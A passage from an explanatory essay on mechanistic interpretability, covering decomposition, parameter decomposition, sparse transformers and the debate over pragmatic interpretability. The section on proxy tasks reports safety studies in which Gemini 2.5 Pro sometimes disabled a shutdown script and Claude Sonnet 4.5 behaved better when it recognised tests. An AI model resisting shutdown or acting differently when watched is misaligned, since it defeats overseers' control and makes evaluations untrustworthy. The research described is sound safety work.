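Two neighbouring offices, each with two thermometers, show what follows from this. Air mixes quickly within an office, but heat passes slowly through the wall. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the temperatures in the first office and $x_3$ and $x_4$ those in the second, the temperatures one minute later might be

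$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1'\\x_2'\\x_3'\\x_4'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.39&0.01&0\\0.39&0.60&0&0.01\\0.01&0&0.60&0.39\\0&0.01&0.39&0.60\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\\x_4\end{pmatrix}$$

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each office, and the small numbers outside the blocks represent the wall. If one office starts out evenly warm and the other evenly cool, about 90% of the gap between them remains after five minutes. A difference between two thermometers in the same office almost entirely disappears in that time. For the first few minutes, one can therefore treat each office as if the other did not exist. Later, one temperature per office is enough, so two numbers replace four. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) worked out the general version, in which a system splits into independent subsystems plus a simpler system with one variable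 for each subsystem.

Near-decomposability would make a network much easier to understand, because researchers could study one part at a time and summarise the rest. But they need a reason to expect it. Herbert Simon's best-known argument is a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus has to start again whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds each watch from 111 stable subassemblies of ten pieces each, and loses only the one he is working on when interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora completes about nine in ten of his subassemblies. Evolution likewise has to build complicated organisms out of forms that are already stable. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) uses natural selection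 to explain why all multicelled organisms appear to be nearly decomposable.

Even in biology, researchers have to check whether a system has separable parts. In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson described two strategies for explaining a system. Decomposition divides it into components, and localisation assigns particular tasks to particular components. They called these strategies heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but can mislead, and traced how scientists' choices led them to different explanations. *Decomposing complexity* examines one of Bechtel and Richardson's challenges, that biochemical pathways may lack the modular structure biochemists rely on when they study the parts in isolation. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already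 contains explanations that violate both strategies. In an introduction to Simon's 1962 paper, Paul Cilliers called near-decomposability a little optimistic, because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict.

If the superposition hypothesis is correct, a trained network may have separate features that share the same neurons, so decomposition would work but localisation to neurons would not. Parallel routes also make localisation harder, because deleting one route may leave the behaviour intact.

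Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, gives less reason to expect separable parts than either engineering or evolution does. Engineers keep parts separate so that different people can build, test, repair and understand them, which training does not require. Evolution relies on random mutations, which are less likely to do damage when changing one part doesn't affect the others. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight given the current values of all the others, so it can change one part and compensate elsewhere in the same step. It also doesn't lose unfinished work, as the watchmaker Tempus does in Herbert Simon's parable. And a dense layer has no equivalent of the walls that slow the flow of heat between offices in Simon's other example, since every neuron can influence every neuron in the next layer.

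But some pressure towards separate parts remains. Training calculates each weight's adjustment as if the other weights stayed fixed. If an output is the product of ten weights and training raises each by 10%, the predicted rise is 100%, but the true rise is 159%. Strongly interacting weights therefore disrupt one another's updates, which supports Pope's point that parts have to remain usable while other parts change. Smaller steps reduce the problem, though, so it is unclear how strong this pressure is.

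The task itself may be a better reason to expect separable parts in a network. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added, and Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate circuits for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. There is less reason to expect separate circuits for tasks that do not divide so neatly.

Experiments on small systems don't settle which kind of search favours separable parts. Kumar and colleagues' skull networks fit the argument from evolution, since only the bred one, not the trained one, had separable controls. But Wolfram also produced his grids through random changes and selection, and he usually found no recognisable plan in them.

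Herbert Simon's result about the long run transfers poorly to neural networks. It depends on fast interactions settling down before slow ones matter, but a network runs each layer only once for a given position in the text, so nothing has time to settle. A weaker version might still hold, in which one part of a network depends on another only through a few summary quantities, as in Vaintrob's picture of separate scales. Researchers can test this for any proposed division into parts by changing the details inside one part while holding its summary quantities fixed, then measuring how much the other parts respond.

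### Laws for aggregate quantities

In physics, a few measurements can describe a system with an enormous number of parts. Jamie Simon and colleagues hope for something similar in deep learning. Their proposed theory, learning mechanics, would predict aggregate properties of networks' training, internal representations, final weights and performance. They compare training to the motion of an object, with the weights as its position and the gradients as the forces on it. Researchers already know the equations and can measure everything, so Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information.

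One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With standard settings, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. Theorists studied what happens as the width grows towards infinity and found a way to rescale the settings that keeps the best rate almost constant. Developers can then find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Scaling laws describe how the error falls as models, datasets and computation grow, although no theory can yet reliably predict from first principles how fast it falls.

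None of this requires knowing what a single neuron does. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They call learning mechanics the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals its psychology. They compare this division to Marr's three levels.

Modular addition shows roughly how much a theory of training could explain. Such a theory might explain why networks learn to add with waves, and theorists have already built on the finding that they do. It would probably not predict which frequencies a particular network uses, because these vary with the random starting weights, so researchers would still have to look inside the network to find them.

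Physicists can ignore individual gas molecules because the molecules are interchangeable and their differences average out, which is not true of the weights in a trained network. A law for the average error would also miss rare but dangerous responses. The analogy with physics therefore supports the search for regularities across many networks much better than it supports conclusions about a particular mechanism in one model.

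Learning mechanics, a proposed theory of how networks train, could help interpretability by testing its assumptions. Simon and colleagues list four to examine: that features are directions, that features and circuits sit in identifiable components, that each matters on only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler modules. The second and fourth closely resemble localisation and decomposition. The aim, not yet achieved, is to derive each assumption from the data and the training process, or show when it fails. This would give researchers a reason to expect separable parts in some kinds of network and not others, which none of the analogies with brains or organisms can do.

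### An empirical science of formal objects

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science" because it applies the experimental methods of natural science to abstract structures, which formal scientists such as mathematicians usually study by proving theorems. A trained network is a fully specified function, but researchers mostly study it by experiment because knowing the function does not tell them why it generalises as it does. Unlike physicists, who use mathematics to describe what they observe, interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and make observations to understand it. They do resemble physicists in explaining their observations by positing things they cannot observe, with features in the role of subatomic particles.

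Because a neural network is a formal object, measurement error largely disappears, and researchers can sometimes prove what an experiment could only suggest, which biologists cannot do. Wu and colleagues, for example, turned explanations of small networks into guarantees of accuracy. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the field's position to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body, citing the microprocessor study. Exact knowledge of the parts did not produce an explanation in that study, and it has not done so for large networks.

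Because neural networks are artificial, researchers can build ones whose algorithm they already know and check whether a method recovers it, the kind of test Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to run on the chip. Such a network would probably be tidier than a trained one, so a method's failure would be more informative than its success. Pope suggests that researchers can also try to train networks that are easier to read, for instance by rewarding sparse connections between neurons, but he warns that a network might satisfy the measure of readability without becoming more readable.

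Like the natural sciences, interpretability has to generalize from samples. The network is a fixed mathematical object, but the texts and images people give it come from the world, and nobody can list them all. Repeating an experiment on the same 300 prompts gives the same result, but does not show whether that result holds for other prompts. If an explanation is wrong on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 300 will miss every failure about 5% of the time. A sample that excludes the kind of prompt on which the explanation fails will miss every failure, however large it is.

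## Keeping the assumption and changing the method

When a method fails to explain a network, researchers can conclude either that people can't understand the network or that the method looked for the wrong kind of part. They have mostly drawn the second conclusion. While continuing to assume that networks are comprehensible, they have moved in a little over a decade from studying single neurons to studying directions in activation space, and some now propose studying components of the weights.

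### Two waves and two crises

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and standards that researchers in a field share. In his account, a young field has no agreed theory or body of facts. Once its researchers settle on a paradigm, they use it to solve puzzles, but some results, which Kuhn called anomalies, don't fit. When enough anomalies accumulate, researchers begin to question their basic assumptions, and the field is in crisis until most researchers adopt a paradigm that handles the anomalies better.

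In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey applies this account to his own field. He argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, because it took nearly all its ideas from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of the mind through simple neural networks. For example, researchers who look for the inputs that most excite a neuron are doing what the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959. Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", smaller paradigms with their own concepts and methods.

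The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. Some machine learning researchers doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so just finding some, often in single neurons, was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that caused the crisis. Sharkey finds this odd because neuroscientists had known of similar neurons in brains for years, perhaps since 1998.

Sharkey dates the second wave from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues published a detailed study of superposition in toy models. Researchers then turned from neurons to directions, and soon to sparse autoencoders. In his view, this wave entered its own crisis in 2025. The anomalies include the failures of autoencoders described earlier. Researchers also lack a satisfactory definition of a feature, and it is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads. He thinks the final trigger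 was the Google DeepMind team's finding that a simple probe detected harmful prompts better than classifiers built on an autoencoder.

Sharkey calls his history vague and partly subjective, and he accepts that researchers still make progress with second-wave methods. He also has a stake in this history, since his own team developed the approach he suggests for a third wave.

The ideas of the second wave may never have been solid enough to count as a paradigm. A good paradigm explains existing data, covers many cases and helps researchers predict new ones. The linear representation hypothesis does poorly on prediction. If researchers look for a direction that represents sarcasm and fail to find one, their data may be bad, the model may lack the concept, or it may represent sarcasm in some other form. The hypothesis doesn't help them decide which explanation is right, so they mostly invoke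 it after a search has succeeded.

The superposition hypothesis is more useful, but polysemantic neurons don't establish it. Suppose two neurons carry two features, one along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features completely. The field has one rigorous framework, an algebraic account of which positions a transformer's attention heads attend to and what information they copy. But it describes a model as products of very large matrices, which someone still has to interpret.

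Sharkey partly agrees, conceding that anyone who sees mechanistic interpretability as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience could reasonably say that it has no paradigm yet. The disagreement affects what researchers can learn from a crisis. They would have learned something about networks if a precise theory of the form of a network's computation had failed, but problems with a loosely stated hypothesis may only show them that they hadn't stated it precisely.

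### Taking the weights apart

Autoencoders analyse activations, which are the results of a network's computation. Parameter decomposition instead tries to divide up the weights, which determine how the network computes. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. But if they form a single mechanism, researchers should be able to delete that mechanism without changing how the network processes a text about tax law.

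The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows what such a division looks like. The matrix that writes the three features into the two neurons is the sum of three simpler matrices, one per feature:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5&0\\0&0.87&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-0.5\\0&0&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

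If only the first feature is active, deleting the second and third matrices does not change the output. Each of the three matrices is also as simple as possible, because it reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. Standard matrix factorisations would find at most two parts, because the original matrix has only two rows.

There are infinitely many ways to write a network's weights as a sum. To choose among them, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the principle that the shortest description of something is the best one. They derive three requirements:

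- The components must add up to the original weights.
- The network should need as few components as possible for any given input.
- Each component should be simple, which means that it reads and writes few directions in few layers.

Training starts by running the original network on an input. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights, are used to estimate how much each component contributed. The next step runs the network with only the highest-ranked components and adjusts them to match the original output. Penalties push the sum of all the components towards the original weights and keep each component simple.

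Braun and colleagues tried this on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In one that represented 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components pointed almost exactly in the right directions, though they were about 6.5% too short. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The method still found a component for each function. It largely succeeded again when the 50 neurons were split between two layers, although more of the components then mixed two functions.

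The method was impractical for real models. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the guess with a stricter test. They divided each weight matrix into parts that read one direction and write one direction, and trained small auxiliary networks to predict each part's importance for a given input. The original network should then give nearly the same output with any weights of the form

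$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

where $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is one part, $g_c$ is its predicted importance, and $m_c$ is how much of it remains. A part with importance 1 has to stay as it is, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. Nobody can check every combination, so training tries random ones.

The test covers combinations because parts could otherwise cancel one another unnoticed. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 6. A bad decomposition might contain two parts that each multiply by 6, one labelled important for cats and the other for dogs, plus a part that multiplies by −6 and is never labelled important. The three correctly add up to 6. Keeping only the first part also gives the right answer on a cat, so the network appears to have separate mechanisms for cats and dogs. But deleting only the −6 part leaves 12, so testing a random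 combination close to this one would expose the mistake.

The new version recovered the 40 features with lengths off by about 1%, and it worked on networks the first version could not handle. It also contradicted an earlier result. In the network with 100 functions, the first version had divided the matrix that writes the neurons' output into about 100 parts, one for each function. The new version found 50 parts that nearly always acted together, making them in effect a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting.

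The approach can produce results that its developers reject, which is a strength. But they were not sure beforehand what the right answer for that matrix was, even though the network had only 50 neurons. For a language model, nobody has right answers to check the results against.

### Six parts or 150

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. During training, they tested the decomposition on random combinations of parts and also searched for the combinations that would damage the output most. The final decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token.

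The low number fits the premise that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms at a time. Braun and colleagues assume this because without it nobody could divide a network into separate working parts. Their training also rewards low numbers, so it matters how well the selected parts reproduce the model. The original model's loss is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the parts switched on and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 had a similar score of about 10% after replacing only one layer, but the two models differ too much in size for a close comparison.

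The decomposition addresses two of the anomalies on Sharkey's list. One is that autoencoders split features more finely as their dictionaries grow. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in their first paper that parameter decomposition should avoid this, because the parts have to add up to a fixed set of weights. The 2026 study tested this by varying the number of available parts eightfold, and the number in use stayed roughly constant. In transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, the number in use grew with dictionary size. However, a constant number doesn't guarantee that repeated runs find the same parts, and repeated runs of autoencoders did not find the same features.

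The other anomaly is that some computations span several attention heads. One pair of parts makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. When the researchers deleted one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while deleting other parts of the same matrix had little effect. Someone who studied one head at a time would have seen several partial copies of this behaviour instead of a single mechanism.

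The parts were not clearly easier to interpret than the features they would replace. The researchers showed a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they filtered out low importance values, the model did about as well with the parts as with features from transcoders trained in the usual way.

Explanations also grew much longer when the researchers tested them strictly. After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts of the model are enough to raise this to 0.895. Four carry the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other two recognise that a pronoun may follow "lost". The same six parts still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But this explanation treats the rest of the model as irrelevant, and when the researchers searched for changes to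 the rest that would damage the prediction, the probability fell below 0.0005. An explanation with 150 parts kept it at 0.443 under a similar attack. The researchers traced the main routes through this larger explanation but did not try to understand all of it.

The six-part story is only partly true, because those parts push the model towards "her" but don't suppress the routes that would predict other words. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* said that this result casts doubt on the faithfulness of circuits found by most other methods.

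Their own decomposition isn't robust to longer attacks either. After a 20-step search, the KL divergence (a standard measure of difference) between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions had almost nothing in common. The announcement, reproduced by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), nevertheless describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That seems optimistic, since even GPT-3 has about 2,600 times as many parameters as the model they decomposed.

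### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can also change the network instead of the method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

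To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, an automatic procedure removed as many neurons and other small units as it could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. To remove a unit, they fixed its activation at its average over the training data. They measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting its connections. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

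The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the answer.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the cut-off were 0.15, the circuit would be right for both kinds of list in a ten-token text, because a simple list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2. But if the nested list runs to 20 tokens, its average also falls to 0.1, and the circuit should predict only one closing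 bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes this error on long lists. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by placing an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

These examples come from three tasks that Gao and colleagues chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could only partly interpret the circuit. Their pruning sets all the other units to their averages at once, which is a milder test than the one that the six-part account of "her" failed. They accept that full confidence requires a stricter test.

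Sparse models are easier to understand, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so the value of sparse models for understanding the systems people use depends on whether the findings transfer to dense models.

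Some evidence suggests that dense models use circuits similar to those found in sparse models. Dense models of comparable ability also fail on long nested lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two kinds of model share some variables. However, the training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so the results don't show that sparse and dense models develop the same circuits independently.

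The readability of sparse models doesn't seem to carry over to dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of dense models. Studying a sparse model may therefore help researchers learn which mechanisms to look for in a dense model without making the dense model's own weights easier to read.

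### When is a new unit progress?

Researchers who blame the unit may be right, as the case of modular multiplication showed, but they need a way to tell whether a new unit is an advance or an excuse. It is an advance if it explains the anomaly that the old one could not and correctly predicts something its proposers did not already know. Its proposers should also be able to say what result would make them abandon it.

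The move from neurons to directions resolved the anomaly of polysemantic neurons, but its predictions have been less successful. Researchers found many readable directions, as they expected. They also made a riskier prediction, that different autoencoders would converge on one list of features, and so far the autoencoders have not. This is evidence about autoencoders and perhaps about linear features, but people might still be able to understand the network in some other form.

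Parameter decomposition has the clearest success on an old anomaly, feature splitting. Its developers predicted that larger decompositions would not split features, then tested the prediction. Its definition of a feature is less secure. Sharkey defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, and a mechanism as a component that meets the requirements on the weights. But the requirements can conflict, and researchers have to choose how much each one counts. In the network with 100 functions, too weak a penalty on importance made several parts respond to the same function, while too strong a penalty broke up a single mechanism. Researchers could recognise a good setting there because they had a fairly clear idea of the answer. In a language model, two reasonable settings might yield two different sets of mechanisms.

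The guarantee that nothing is missing is also limited, because the 2026 version makes its components add up to the original weights by including a leftover term for whatever the simple parts don't capture. Removing that term raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, so it mattered little there, but in a harder case it could contain much of the computation.

Deliberate attacks are a test that parameter decomposition can fail. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, and they may be right, because a long enough search can combine parts in ways that never occur in normal use. But they would learn more from the test if they set the required level of robustness before decomposing the next model, because otherwise they could treat almost any result as good enough.

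Among the weight-sparse results, the best example of a new prediction is the failure on long lists, which Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit in one model and then found in models they had not trained to be readable. Training sparse networks, however, changes which networks the comprehensibility assumption is about. Success shows that some networks that can do these tasks are readable, but not that ordinary ones are, and a failure to train a large readable model might only reflect poor training methods. Gao and colleagues say that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit the whole programme.

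Researchers could look for signs of this by measuring how explanations grow with model size. The decomposed language model needed about 205 parts per token. If that number grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 1,000 times larger would need about 205,000. Such a decomposition could be sparse, robust and made of simple parts, and still be far too large for anyone to follow. Researchers could test whether the number grows this fast by decomposing a series of increasingly large models to the same accuracy. If it did under several choices of unit, it would be much harder to keep attributing the difficulty to the choice of unit.

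## Working from a weaker assumption

Researchers can look inside a network assuming only that they will find some facts they can use, such as a direction that is active when a request is harmful. This is a weaker assumption than that people can understand most of the network, and it could hold even if most of the computation were too tangled for anyone to follow. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had pursued a much more ambitious goal, announced in December 2025 that it now works this way.

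### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons for working from a weaker assumption. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely or almost completely. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders because a tool that made any activation interpretable would have made many other problems far easier.

The team measured progress by how closely the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, and it now considers this a mistake. Nobody expected the error to reach zero, and it was unclear what a smaller error meant for understanding. The team learned far more from practical tests, including the one in which a linear probe detected harmful prompts better than classifiers built on the autoencoders' features. Larger autoencoders also captured concepts that smaller ones had left in the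 error, which suggests that the error was not just noise from overlapping features.

Other obstacles had nothing to do with autoencoders. When researchers delete one part of a network, later parts often compensate, so the deletion doesn't cleanly show what the deleted part was doing. A full explanation would also have to cover the long chains of reasoning that current systems write and their use of outside tools. Networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the most capable models. The team can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, but now treats it as one bet among several.

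The results the team considers successes came from very incomplete understanding. For example, researchers found internal representations of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing, and steering with them made the model invent answers or decline to answer simple questions. The team thinks networks have some "legible structure", which shows the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks researchers have made progress on the legible structure and very little on the long tail. The team bases this view on its impression of many projects rather than on measurement, and projects that find something legible are more likely to become well known.

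### Proxy tasks

The team now starts from a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Since nobody can study future systems directly, the team chooses a proxy task, which is something measurable on a current model that stands in for the goal. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. They try the methods that take the least effort first, and they aim to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm what they found. The confirmation should not depend on the vocabulary of interpretability. For example, showing that adding a certain direction makes a model blackmail people more often is better than showing that a dictionary entry appears to represent the idea of being tested.

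In one of its own investigations, the team examined whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to being shut down was a sign of a drive for self-preservation or had a harmless explanation. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. A message told it that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem, before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

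The researchers began by reading the reasoning the model wrote before acting. It suggested that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. If that was the cause, clearer instructions should stop the model from resisting shutdown. The researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then complied every time. They ended their investigation there, without examining any activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

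This investigation relied on the model's written reasoning being informative, which is not an assumption about network internals. Google DeepMind also cites a case from Anthropic that does use internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing safety tests, an unexpected improvement. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used one pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for this awareness, then subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

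The researchers did not need to know how the model recognised tests or what it did with that knowledge. But if the direction also contained something related to misbehaving, the intervention could have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this happened, but says researchers have to check for it.

### The case for full understanding

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He stressed that the opinion was only his own.

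Gao compared partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and together they can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who start using one often discover wrong assumptions they hadn't noticed making. He expects full understanding to help most when rival hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model might be hiding its intentions.

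His other reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. If researchers know why a safety method works, they can better predict which changes to the model would make it fail. The Sonnet 4.5 result is weak in this respect, because one successful subtraction doesn't show that the same method will work on the next model.

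Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. Researchers can measure how much worse a model gets when their explanations of its features or circuits replace the real computation. He conceded that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest such tests. He therefore thought that researchers should work towards stricter tests and that the field should reward rigour more.

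As evidence of progress, he compared two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the model's non-attention layers. In the weight-sparse models, the circuit needs only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer circuits also pass a slightly harder test. In both tests, researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with an average. If they average over the task's prompts, and every prompt mentions two people, the average still carries the information that two people are present. Gao and his colleagues averaged over all the training data instead, which removes that information.

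The comparison favours the newer work because, as Gao acknowledged, his team trained new models to be readable, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing one. He guessed that researchers could extend the approach to existing models. He also hoped for a fully readable counterpart of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and thought researchers might learn from it how to build a readable GPT-2. He accepted that full understanding might be impossible.

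One commenter argued that it certainly would be, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Giving people plenty of time to answer one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because to be sure of an answer they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network made it wrong. If defenders settle for good but fallible arguments, the commenter added, it's unclear how their programme differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter, a mathematician, raised the possibility that researchers could explain what the network does in each small region of inputs, yet no single explanation would cover all the regions.

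### How much of a model's performance matters?

An earlier public dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, shows why the two camps read the same results differently. The participants discussed induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". The participants estimated that code doing just this would recover only about 10–20% of what such a head contributes to the model's performance.

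They also discussed what one of them considered the best explained component at the time, a head in GPT-2 Small that mostly stops the model from repeating earlier words. Restricting the head to this role preserved 77% of its contribution. When the researchers also restricted the information that determines which words the head attends to, the figure fell to 30–40%.

A sceptic in the dialogue wanted explanations of large models to reach about 99%, because the small unexplained share could include everything that makes a model more capable, and more dangerous, than its predecessor. The sceptic roughly estimated that losing more than 2% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to GPT-3.5's level.

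The reply was that a stronger model gets a few crucial things right that the weaker one gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, so researchers could study those things directly. Some of the missing performance may also come from the test, because replacing one part of a network disturbs the others. The same participant thought that networks were probably full of dull rules of thumb that interact in complicated ways, and would be surprised if any explanation reached 99%. But he agreed that proving a model safe by listing all its features and finding no deceptive one would require something like 99.9%.

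One proposal in the dialogue would avoid arguments about percentages. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is far better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. If the small model then closed 80% of the gap, the explanation would have captured much of what makes the large model better at the task. This would suit the weaker assumption because researchers would not have to explain anything else in the large model.

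### What proxy tasks reward

The 2026 essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measuring interpretability by practical results will gradually eliminate the search for understanding. Research can succeed by teaching people something about a model's computation or by changing a chosen metric, such as how often the model deceives. The essay warns that only the metric will count in practice. Methods that use internals require more resources than prompting or ordinary training, and if they have to beat those methods on the same task, only the research that does so will survive. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

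The mechanism is plausible, and the Sonnet 4.5 work is an example. Many steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not increase blackmail. A team that had aimed only to suppress those mentions could have settled for any of these directions. Lindsey's team did further exploratory work, and he is wary of relying on measurable tasks until the end of a project. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic turn, raises the same concern about optimising proxy tasks too hard. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that works only when a model writes that it should lie. It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but fail on strategic deception.

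The essay's conclusion is too strong, though, because some proxy tasks measure understanding. In a study by Marks and colleagues, one group gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. Other tasks ask researchers to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a behaviour, or to predict what an intervention will do. A researcher with a wrong explanation can pass such a test by luck, but is unlikely to keep passing. Google DeepMind says that comparisons with simpler methods matter more when researchers are proposing a method than when they are trying to explain something. Whether researchers keep seeking understanding therefore depends on which tasks they choose. The researchers in the Sonnet 4.5 case used internals for control, not understanding, by Google DeepMind's classification.

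### Having a second model describe activations

The essay's main example is a method that turns activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from a single position in a text and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The score is

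$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one, and $\bar h$ is the average over many texts. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7.

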